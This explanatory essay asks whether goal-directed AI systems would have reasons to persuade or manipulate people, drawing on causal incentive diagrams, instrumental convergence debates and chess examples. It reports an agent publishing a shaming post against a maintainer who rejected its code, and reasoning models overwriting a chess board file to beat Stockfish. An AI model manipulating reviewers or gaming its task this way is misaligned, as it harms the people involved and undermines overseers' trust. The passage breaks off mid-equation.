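# Whether a goal-directed AI should be expected to be persuasive

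## What does the question ask?

Developers build an AI system around an objective, a quantity that training or programming pushes the system to make as large as possible. It may be the number of games won, the number of tests a program passes, or how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. None of these objectives refers to people, but some AI safety researchers expect a capable system with such an objective to become good at persuading people and to use that skill. They argue either that influence over people is useful for many goals, or that persuasive skill comes with general ability. Others dispute both arguments.

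Suppose a company sets up a coding agent and tells it to get a change accepted into an open-source software project, without mentioning persuasion. The agent is a language model that can run programs and post messages without a person approving each step. A volunteer reviewer decides which changes go in.

If a friendly reviewer accepts more changes than an irritable one, winning the reviewer over would raise the agent's score. Saying that the agent has an *incentive* to influence the reviewer means only this. Whether the agent could win the reviewer over depends on its *capability*, which is what a system can do when it tries or is asked to. Whether it would try without being asked depends on its *propensity*, which is how often a system does something unprompted. Someone who knows the project's rules can often work out the incentive on paper. Testing capability requires an experiment in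 which researchers instruct the agent to persuade, and testing propensity requires an experiment without that instruction.

Something close to this happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a change submitted by an AI agent named MJ Rathbun because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent searched through his past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh interprets the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He later published a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who said the agent's assignment was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance.

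If Shambaugh's reading is right, the agent had an incentive and acted on it, though he calls the attack "ineffectual". The episode is less clear as evidence of propensity, because the attack was not entirely unprompted. The file that defined the agent's personality contained the line "Don't stand down" and told it to push back when necessary. Nor can anyone check the operator's story. Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human posed as an AI. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) kept the word "allegedly".

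### Incentive, capability and propensity

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give incentives an exact form. They draw a decision problem as a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence, with a node D for the agent's decision, a node U for its score, and further nodes for whatever lies between. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

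$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

given what the agent observes. Here $U_{X_d}$ is the score that would result if X took the value that $d$ would give it while everything else stayed as it was. In words: if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects, the choice would matter to the score. They prove that a graph leaves room for such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U.

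In the reviewer case, the chain runs from the agent's messages, through the reviewer's opinion, to acceptance. It breaks if automated tests alone decide what is accepted, or if the agent cannot affect the reviewer's opinion. Excellent code may improve the reviewer's view of AI as a side effect, but the agent has no incentive to improve that view if its score doesn't depend on it. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the graph also doesn't show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

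An incentive in this sense is a fact about the set-up, and a system may have one without ever acting on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive depends on whether the best available policies would gain or lose from control over something, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its policy.

Capability and propensity are also easy to run together, since both show up as behaviour. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, separate them mathematically. For capability they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

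$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the task's difficulty, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency, on the other hand, can be too weak or too strong for the task at hand, as when an investor is too reckless or too timid. So for propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

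$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where $\theta$ now measures the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ bound the range that suits the task, and $A$ rescales the peak to 1. Removing the upper bound gives back the capability model.

A system with strong communication skills is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks if it has little tendency to manipulate. A low score on a persuasion test therefore doesn't prove that a system is unable to persuade, and a high score is weak evidence about what it does when nobody has told it to persuade.

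Experiments can measure how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how well those cues work. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a language model judge searched conversations about public policy for manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found them in 30.3% of responses when the researchers explicitly steered the tested model, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. How often a model used the cues did not reliably predict how well they worked. Some cues correlated with changes in people's beliefs, but the correlations were mixed.

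### Objectives, goals and scope

A system can have an objective without pursuing anything. A *goal-directed* system chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose the project replaces the reviewer with an automatic check. A goal-directed coding agent that can tell this has happened stops writing friendly explanations because they no longer achieve anything, while a system that has merely picked up the habit of attaching one to every change continues to do so.

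Training might produce either. One argument is that advanced AI will tend towards goal-directedness because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than $5 would have bought. If the assistant only wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, it must be weighing these wants differently from one trade to the next, which loses the user money.

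The AI researcher Rohin Shah had objected that this rules nothing out, since any behaviour maximises something. A creature twitching on the ground might prefer exactly those twitches, and the gym assistant might prefer exactly that series of trades. Grace replies that the argument is about what is likely, and that a system whose actual preferences conflict is under pressure even if an observer can rationalise its behaviour. The system may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more consistent rivals may displace it. She guesses that such reforms usually make a system more goal-directed.

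She doesn't claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans have stayed inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly describes a "non-zero pressure" that presupposes some goal-directedness. So coherence arguments give a reason to expect more goal-directedness than chance would produce, but they leave open whether any particular trained system has it.

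The *scope* of an objective is how much of the world the objective reaches. The wording of the objective is only part of this. As Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, put it, the goal and the environment together induce an agent's incentives. Three things fix the scope, and the coding agent illustrates each:

- What the objective scores: a score for passing tests leaves the reviewer out, while a score for acceptance brings the reviewer in.
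- Which actions are open to the system: an agent that can submit only code has fewer ways to work on a reviewer than one that can also write comments and publish a blog.
- Which consequences the system takes into account: an agent that looks no further than today's change has no use for a reputation, while one that looks a year ahead may cultivate the reviewer's goodwill.

MJ Rathbun's operator widened the agent's range of actions, apparently without much thought, by telling it to set up a website and blog frequently. The operator wanted a convenient way to follow the agent's work, but this meant that an agent assigned to fix bugs could also write for the public.

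### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it by method into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Coercion, such as a threat of bodily harm, does not count as persuasion, because a person can at least in theory resist persuasion.

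An agent that can write to a reviewer could use all of these methods. Posting honest timings that show the new code runs faster would be rational persuasion. Inventing the timings would be deception. The agent could also truthfully say that a sick student is waiting for the change and that the reviewer is holding her up. This would be manipulation without deception, because the remark creates no false belief but works through guilt and has no bearing on the quality of the code. Real exchanges tend to mix methods. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body.

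Their definitions of persuasive and manipulative AI outputs do not require the system to have any intention. An output qualifies if it is likely to convince people and does so by the relevant means. The definitions suit this question because, under them, a text predictor with no goals could still produce persuasive or manipulative text.

Other writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, uses it more broadly, for a loose family of abilities for shifting people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity so that they do what the persuader wants. These include mass persuasion,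 relationship-building and, explicitly, deception. MJ Rathbun's post, which presented invented details as fact, would hardly count as persuasion under Simon's definition but is clearly an attempt at it under Linch's. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system did and still disagree about whether it is persuasive.

*Social skill*, by contrast, is the ability to predict how people will react and to use that prediction to get a desired response. Someone can have the first part of this ability without the second, for example by foreseeing that a reviewer will be annoyed but not knowing what to write to prevent it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) criticises existing tests of "theory of mind", the understanding of other people's mental states, for measuring prediction by a spectator. It proposes a persuasion game, MindGames, to test whether a player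 can act on such an understanding. In the hard version, the player has to ask what another party believes and values, work out which piece of information would change that party's choice, and disclose it.

Persuasion doesn't always require modeling the other person's beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the follow-up study, reports the finding stated in its title. Human players seemed to plan around the other party's beliefs when the game required it, and to use other strategies with more cooperative human targets. A good argument may work on most people who read it, whether or not its author has thought about them. So a system could be persuasive with only modest social skill.

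### Two routes to a persuasive system

A system may come to persuade people because persuasion serves its goal. Persuasion is then an *instrumental goal*, one pursued only because it helps to reach another goal. This requires a goal-directed system, an objective whose scope includes some person's reaction, and enough understanding of the situation to recognize that persuasion would help achieve the objective.

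A model may also become persuasive as a side effect of training for something else. A model that learns to predict text has to predict sermons, sales letters and closing speeches, and what it learns from them may let it write persuasively. This doesn't require the model to have a goal or anyone to have wanted it to persuade. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that chatbots can persuade people even when nobody explicitly designed them to.

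An AI can have a reason to persuade people without being good at it, and the reverse. Imagine an agent trained almost entirely on code, which correctly works out that acceptance of its work depends on the reviewer's mood and sends a clumsy, off-putting note. It is using persuasion as a means but has no talent for it. A text predictor may be able to write a moving appeal on request without working towards any outcome. So showing that today's language models lack stable goals would not show that they are unpersuasive, and showing that they can sway people in experiments would not show that they have any reason to.

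MJ Rathbun's post fits both routes. Perhaps the agent worked out that public pressure might reverse the decision. Or perhaps it produced the kind of text that tends to follow a rejection, because it had learned from many aggrieved blog posts and its personality file told it not to stand down. We can't tell which from the wording of the post, but we might be able to tell with the test in Kenton and colleagues' definition. That would mean running the agent again in a project where the reviewer's opinion has no effect on which contributions are accepted, making sure the agent can tell, and seeing whether it still writes the post.

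## When does a goal that never mentions people give a reason to persuade them?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that if something would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and lists five examples: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, for instance, can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off.

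Persuasion isn't on the list, though one exception involves something close to it. Bostrom expects agents to protect their goals from change, but he allows that an agent might adopt a new goal, such as honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, because potential partners would otherwise refuse to deal with it. In such cases, other people's beliefs about the agent limit what it can achieve.

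The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if reaching a goal involves interacting with a system's programmers or users, the system has an incentive by default to "optimize" those people. An AI that aims to improve itself does better if its programmers don't interfere. Even an AI that follows instructions will predict more success if the instructions are easy. For example, a coding agent that fixes whatever bugs its operator assigns will fix a larger share of them if it persuades the operator to assign simple ones.

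Spelled out for persuasion, the argument needs five premises:

- The system chooses its actions for their expected effect on its score.
- The score depends on what some person believes, wants or does.
- The system can change this by communicating with the person.
- The change is worth more to the score than anything else the system could do with the same effort, allowing for the risk that the attempt goes wrong.
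- The system understands its situation well enough to work this out.

None of them mentions what the goal is about, so a goal about code or digits could lead to persuasion. Yudkowsky's entry doesn't weigh benefits against drawbacks. Bostrom does, at least for the items on his list. He argues that better technology has to be worth the resources needed to get it and learn to use it, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. By the same logic, an agent whose reviewer accepts all working code has no need to persuade anyone.

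Bostrom also dislikes calling such goals "drives". He points out that people don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though filing them averts trouble that would get in the way of much else. Likewise, the argument doesn't imply that the system would value influencing people for its own sake. If persuasion stopped helping the system achieve its goal, it would no longer have a reason to persuade anyone.

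### Drawing the path

The premises about the score and the person correspond exactly to conditions in *causal influence diagrams*, the graphs Everitt and colleagues use to define an incentive. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through the variable to the score. Without the first half of the chain, the variable takes the same value whatever the agent decides, and without the second half, changing the variable doesn't change the score.

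A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, though. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any graph with such a path, some set of probabilities and pay-offs produces an incentive, but other sets may not. For example, messages might improve a reviewer's opinion, but never by enough to change a decision.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and has clicks as its objective. The algorithm picks the posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, although the objective counts only clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the algorithm might raise the click rate by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions.

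The algorithm would score higher if users arrived with more predictable opinions, so control over those initial opinions would be valuable. But a control incentive also requires that the agent can affect the variable. The algorithm has no such incentive here, because no arrow leads from the posts back to what the user thought before seeing them.

### When persuasion pays

Whether persuasion is worth the effort depends on numbers that the graph doesn't contain. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example has a working patch and an hour of effort left. The reviewer will accept the patch with probability 0.65 if the agent spends the hour improving the code, and 0.80 if it spends the hour on a persuasive message. The score is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so the message is the better choice.

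Now suppose that the message backfires with probability $q$, and that an annoyed reviewer never accepts the patch. Persuasion pays only while

$$0.80(1-q) > 0.65, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < 1 - \frac{0.65}{0.80} \approx 0.19.$$

A risk of one in five is too high. The limit depends on how well the alternatives work. If better code alone would get the patch accepted 75% of the time, persuasion is worthwhile only while $q$ is below about 0.06. An agent that is better at persuasion also has more reason to use it. If it writes so well that a successful message raises the chance of acceptance to 95%, it can tolerate a risk of up to about 0.32.

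A longer horizon can raise or lower the limit on $q$. Suppose the score counts accepted patches, and the agent will send ten more to the same reviewer. If a backfire leads the reviewer to reject all of them, while a success helps only with today's patch, the agent should send the message only if $q$ is below about 0.02. If a success instead creates lasting goodwill, so that the reviewer accepts each later patch with probability 0.90 without another message, the limit rises to about 0.27. A long horizon therefore gives the agent a reason to care about its relationship with the reviewer, which may favor sending the message to build goodwill or withholding it to avoid a backfire.

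If an AI's objective is "the tests pass", the reviewer doesn't affect whether the AI achieves it. Persuading the reviewer therefore gains the AI nothing, and writing the message takes an hour it could have spent on the code.

This holds only if the path is absent from the world as well as from the causal diagram. A maintainer who has to approve each test run, or who can edit the tests, is on the path, and so is an operator who can stop the agent halfway. Everitt and colleagues mention computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI would seek to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, and they read it as a control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. They also acknowledge that their method works only if the causal relationships are known. Developers can remove some paths by redesigning the objective, but only after identifying them.

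### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if power, technology and resources would be valuable for an agent to have, it doesn't follow that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his own goals, he writes, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since this would only delay the milk. When people argue that an AI "will be incentivised" to seek power, they can mean that power would be valuable to it or that pursuing power would be rational. Gallow warns that the first claim is easier to establish, but the second is needed to predict behaviour.

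The same reasoning applies to persuasion. If an AI can gain the ability to persuade without giving anything up, having it is never a disadvantage, so in that sense it is useful for every goal. But as Gallow points out in discussing power, birthday candles acquired on the same terms are also useful in that sense.

In the reviewer case, suppose that the hour of extra work on the code adds 0.10 to the chance of acceptance whatever the reviewer's mood. A neutral reviewer then accepts the unimproved patch with probability 0.55 and the improved one with 0.65, while a friendly reviewer accepts them with 0.80 and 0.90. Let the risk of a backfire be 0.25. Sending the message gives $0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$, which is worse than the 0.65 from improving the code. If the message took no time, the agent could send it and improve the code as well, which would give $0.90 \times 0.75 = 0.675$. The agent therefore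 has a reason to want the message's effect on the reviewer, but not enough reason to give up the hour of work on the code.

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the agent in this example has a control incentive even though its best course is to leave the reviewer alone, because the definition isolates the effect on the reviewer. Even when a diagram shows a path through a person, we still have to calculate whether persuading them is the system's best course before concluding that it has a reason to do so.

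Whether persuasion helps a goal depends on the alternative. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments require an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. With the figures above, the message raises the chance of acceptance if the alternative is to do nothing more (0.60 against 0.55) but lowers it if the alternative is to improve the code (0.60 against 0.65). An argument that influence "promotes" nearly every goal may rely on the comparison with doing nothing more.

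Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagines drawing them at random, so that no outcome is favoured in advance and we can't infer the agent's desire for one outcome from its desire for another. Under these assumptions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. But when there are more than two acts to choose from, some can still be more likely than others to be the one the agent most prefers.

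One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result is as good or as bad as that result. An act with many possible results averages them, which tends to make it middling, and middling acts seldom win. For desires that follow a normal distribution, the relevant measure is

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act A leads to outcome W. It equals 1 when the result is certain and shrinks as the probability spreads out.

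Gallow notes that a plan to eliminate humanity might depend sensitively on how people responded, and so might leave more to chance than the alternatives. Persuasion also works through people's responses, but it leaves more to chance than improving the code only when the persuader is unreliable. The bias against leaving things to chance therefore favors persuasion if the persuader is reliable enough. On a measure where higher scores mean less is left to chance, improving the code scores 0.74 and a message that never backfires scores 0.82, if we distinguish only acceptance from rejection. With a 20% risk of a backfire, counted as a third outcome, the message drops to 0.69.

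The other relevant bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Only one plan takes the first prize, and all the others begin by waiting, so an agent with random desires will probably wait. Defenders of convergence can use the same reasoning to answer the equal-odds result. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, most of the preferred plans may start the same way. If most of the plans open to an agent began with gaining somebody's cooperation, we could expect it to start there without knowing its goal. This is plausible for an agent that depends on people for accounts, permissions and money, but not for a program that runs alone.

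But a bias towards keeping choices open can favour risky actions. Gallow points out that it would favour a round of Russian roulette over a safe option that ended the game, since each round survived brings another decision. An agent might likewise favour a risky message because success would give it many more choices, even if failure would get it banned.

The random sampling is open to question. In a reply to comments, Gallow said that the assumption to challenge was how he spreads probabilities over desires, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. Judging whether an AI has a reason to persuade people often doesn't require a distribution, because someone chose the AI's objective. The recommender's developers chose clicks, and the coding agent's operator asked for accepted patches. Even if training gives a system goals that differ from its objective, those goals are unlikely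 to be a random draw. Gallow grants that training for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely, and sets the point aside only to test Bostrom's argument.

Gallow's insistence on considering downsides is the part of his argument that still applies when the objective is known. Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligence could acquire power with few downsides. He answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so the suggestion assumes something about its desires. The suggestion is more plausible in the reviewer case, where the downsides are an hour of work and a risk of annoying someone. Both can be measured in chances of acceptance, and a more skilful agent would need less time and run a smaller risk.

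### What carries over from the critique of power-seeking

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes much the same distinction as Gallow. He adds that arguments for existential risk need a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue some goal so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He doubts this claim. He says he hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

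Even a modest goal, such as getting a patch accepted, can give an agent a reason to persuade people. The agent's other values matter mostly for whether it manipulates people. An agent that gives enough weight to honesty has a reason to post real timings to show that its patch is fast, but not to invent them, even if invented timings would work better.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a scruple only raises the price. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. Suppose the agent cares about the state of one region, but by no more than an amount $c$. They prove that its best plan will still take resources from that region if the gain elsewhere exceeds $c$. In the reviewer case, a concern for honesty worth $c$ changes the condition for a manipulative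 message to

$$0.80(1-q) - c > 0.65.$$

If there is no risk of a backfire, a concern worth 0.20 keeps the agent honest, but one worth 0.10 doesn't. If the stakes rise from one patch to a hundred, even a concern worth 0.20 may not be enough.

Thorstad regards this as a familiar problem about trade-offs, with familiar answers such as constraints that no gain can override, limits on how much any gain can count, or aversion to risk. Designers could also give the protected region a large weight. These answers would work against manipulation too, but they don't settle whether developers can reliably train such constraints into a system.

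He also complains that many arguments assume artificial agents will be clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. This complaint applies poorly to manipulation, because an agent that understands why people would object can manipulate them better. Understanding the objections would restrain it only if it also cared about them, and Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are separate questions, but asks for an argument that artificial agents will badly lack the motivation to act on what they understand.

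His own evidence on this is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when a user describes it, but it does not show that an agent in the middle of a task would decline to flatter a reviewer.

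Thorstad's main formal target is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which tries to show by counting that most goals favour keeping options open. They measure the power of a state $s$ by how well an agent could expect to do from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in the state, $V^*_R$ is the best total reward the agent can collect from it, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and the average is over the rewards that the agent might have. In one example, the agent can enter a room that leads to several further states, or enter a shutdown state that leads nowhere. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. If the values of shutdown and one of those further states are swapped, the agent will avoid shutdown. Turner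 and colleagues prove that, across all such rearrangements, the choice that leads to more states is optimal at least as often as the other.

One could argue in the same way that most goals favour keeping reviewers friendly, because a friendly reviewer leaves more futures open than an annoyed one. Thorstad's objections apply equally to this argument. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Many rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour robbing an old lady over helping her across the street, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become a robber. The number of futures also depends on how one defines the states. When Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. One could likewise add states in which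 the agent leaves a reviewer alone, until most goals favoured doing that.

Turner gives a partial reply in a later paper with Prasad Tadepalli, where they speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent. If so, a count over rewards would be informative about trained systems. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they have proved. He seems right that counting arguments only weakly support the general claim that most goals favour persuasion. But the reviewer calculation doesn't rely on counting. It starts from one objective and one set of probabilities, so its result is less general. Someone who thinks a particular system has a reason to persuade has to show how people affect its progress towards its goal and what it would gain by persuading them.

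### Incentive without skill

A goal that never mentions people gives a system a reason to persuade someone when three conditions hold. The person's later beliefs or actions must affect the system's score, the system's messages must be able to change those beliefs or actions, and the expected gain must exceed what the same effort would achieve elsewhere and outweigh any concern the system has for the person's interests. These conditions can change during a task. For example, a reviewer's opinion may not affect the score while the tests are running, but may matter a great deal if the tests fail and someone has to decide whether to make an exception.

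A system can meet the conditions and still be bad at persuasion. Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive in terms of the best policies available in a set-up, and the best policy may include a message that the actual system couldn't write. For example, an agent's messages might backfire 40% of the time while it estimates the risk at 10%. It would expect a 72% chance of acceptance from sending the message and prefer this to the 65% chance from improving the code, but its actual chance after sending the message would be 48%.

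## Why does a chess program not talk its opponent into losing?

Deep Blue, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no means of saying anything to him and no representation of his state of mind. These limits in its design, rather than its objective, confined it to chess. Nervous players make more mistakes than calm ones, so a program whose objective is to win could improve its chances by rattling its opponent.

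In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sees very little chance of stating objectives completely and correctly in the real world, unlike in artificial environments such as a simulated Go board. He thinks a fixed objective is suitable only if people can state everything they care about within the machine's "scope of action". On a board, "win" nearly meets this condition because no legal move can hurt anybody. If the machine can also talk, "win" leaves out most of what a human opponent would care about.

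### What keeps an engine on the board

An ordinary engine can only make legal moves, its model of the world contains only positions, and its training games reward nothing except results on the board. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, explain how such a program values a position. A won game counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. In principle, one can work backwards from the finished games to every other position:

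$$V(s) = \max_{a}\,\min_{b}\,V(s_{ab}),$$

where $a$ is one of the program's legal moves, $b$ is one of the opponent's legal replies, and $s_{ab}$ is the position after both. Chess has too many positions for this, so engines look some moves ahead and estimate the rest. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its estimates by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. In 2017 it played 100 games against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, and won 28 and drew 72.

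The opponent appears in the formula only as "min", a player who always finds the best reply. Nothing in the formula represents nerves, so the engine can't take them into account.

If a developer added a chat box to a chess program and changed nothing else, the engine would have no basis for choosing one message over another, because no message moves a piece and so all of them have the same value. More self-play wouldn't help much. Whatever helps one player in chess hurts the other, so a copy that let its opponent's messages sway its moves would do worse than one that ignored them, and training would tend to produce players that ignore the chat box.

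Adding human psychology to the engine's model changes how it values moves, even without a chat box. Miller and colleagues consider a program that plays perfectly and has reached a drawn position. Several moves may keep the draw, and the formula gives each of them 0.5. But against a person, one move may lead to a position that no grandmaster would get wrong, and another to a position with a single saving reply that is hard to find. If the person loses 2% of the time from the first position and 30% of the time from the second, the moves are worth 0.51 and 0.65 in practice.

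An engine has to predict human mistakes to detect that difference. Miller and colleagues mention that McIlroy-Young and others had some success at this with a customised version of AlphaZero. They guess that without such knowledge even a perfect player might beat a world-class human no more than 99% of the time, though they stress that the number is rough. Russell writes that a machine that assumes humans are perfectly rational might conclude from a single blunder that the player wanted to lose.

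An engine that steers towards difficult positions chooses legal moves for their effect on a human mind, but it isn't persuading anyone, because it works through the difficulty of the board and not through communication. If the developer then adds the chat box and the model covers how people play after reading a message, the messages no longer all have the same value, and the engine has a reason to send the one it predicts will most harm the opponent's play.

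The developer could instead leave psychology out of the model and replace self-play with games against people. Training would then strengthen whatever behavior tended to come before a win. If people blundered more often after a remark about the clock, the program would make the remark more often, even though no part of it represented nervousness. This is hard to do in practice because it takes an enormous number of games. Miller and colleagues want to run millions of training rounds quickly, so they would train with AI players first and bring in people afterwards.

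They propose using such training to build a chess system that has to persuade. A player receives advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether it is a friendly adviser, whose objective is that the player wins, or a hostile one, whose objective is that the player loses. The hostile adviser has to recommend bad moves that look good, which depends on how people see the board. The friendly adviser has to be convincing too, because the best moves can look strange and the hostile adviser can say anything the friendly one can. The player's beliefs matter to both objectives, though neither mentions them, because the player decides whether to follow the advice.

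Distrust gives the player only limited protection. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of $N$ doors and an adviser who knows which door it is. A player who can't evaluate the advice should still follow it if the chance that the adviser is friendly is above $1/N$. With ten doors, the player should follow even an adviser who is probably hostile, as long as the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 10%.

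### Winning by changing the game

Early in 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models more actions to choose from than a chess engine has. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the researchers told the models to beat Stockfish and let them enter moves through a command line on the computer running the game. The models could also use the command line to run other programs and change files, and each had a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning.

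The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model. Some models altered the game instead of playing it, for instance by overwriting the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. Others used Stockfish to find their moves. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"* reports such attempts at rates of 37% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 11% for DeepSeek R1. Both are early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they act. In one game o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

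According to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, only two of the models tested, including o1-preview, broke the rules without explicit prompting. The others tested included o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview. o1-preview won 6% of its games by breaking the rules, and about one in six of its attempts to do so succeeded. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar things only after a hint that normal play would fail.

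*Explanatory Engagement* describes the models as starting from a losing position, while the press reports describe games in which a model fell behind. Either way, the models had almost no chance of winning honestly. OpenAI's o3, the strongest language model in *LLM CHESS* (2025), peaked at a rating of about 758, far below master level, and Stockfish is much stronger than any human. If only a win counts, even an unreliable trick is better than a nearly certain loss. The rates therefore don't measure how often the models would have altered a game they had a fair chance of winning.

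The experiment also doesn't show whether the models would have tried persuasion, because Stockfish doesn't read messages and talking to it could not have helped. It shows that some models with the goal of winning will use means other than playing chess when they are available. We would need a human opponent and a chat window to show that they would also try to persuade a person. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, also point out that the experiment covers a single toy setting.

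### The same score under a different training method

Palisade expanded what the models could do. Developers can also widen the scope of an objective by changing how a system learns, without changing its score or available actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The "shift" in the title is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its users like.

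Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when acting on it would raise the score but the learner behaves as if it weren't there. They call it "revealed" if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to act on it more often than chance.

In their simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, and the score is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But there is a trick. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Otherwise the first number varies, with variance $\sigma^2$. The second number always has variance 1. The expected error per round is then

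$$\sigma^2 + 1 \ \text{ for predicting zero}, \qquad 0 + 1 + 0.5^2 \ \text{ for predicting just over } 0.5.$$

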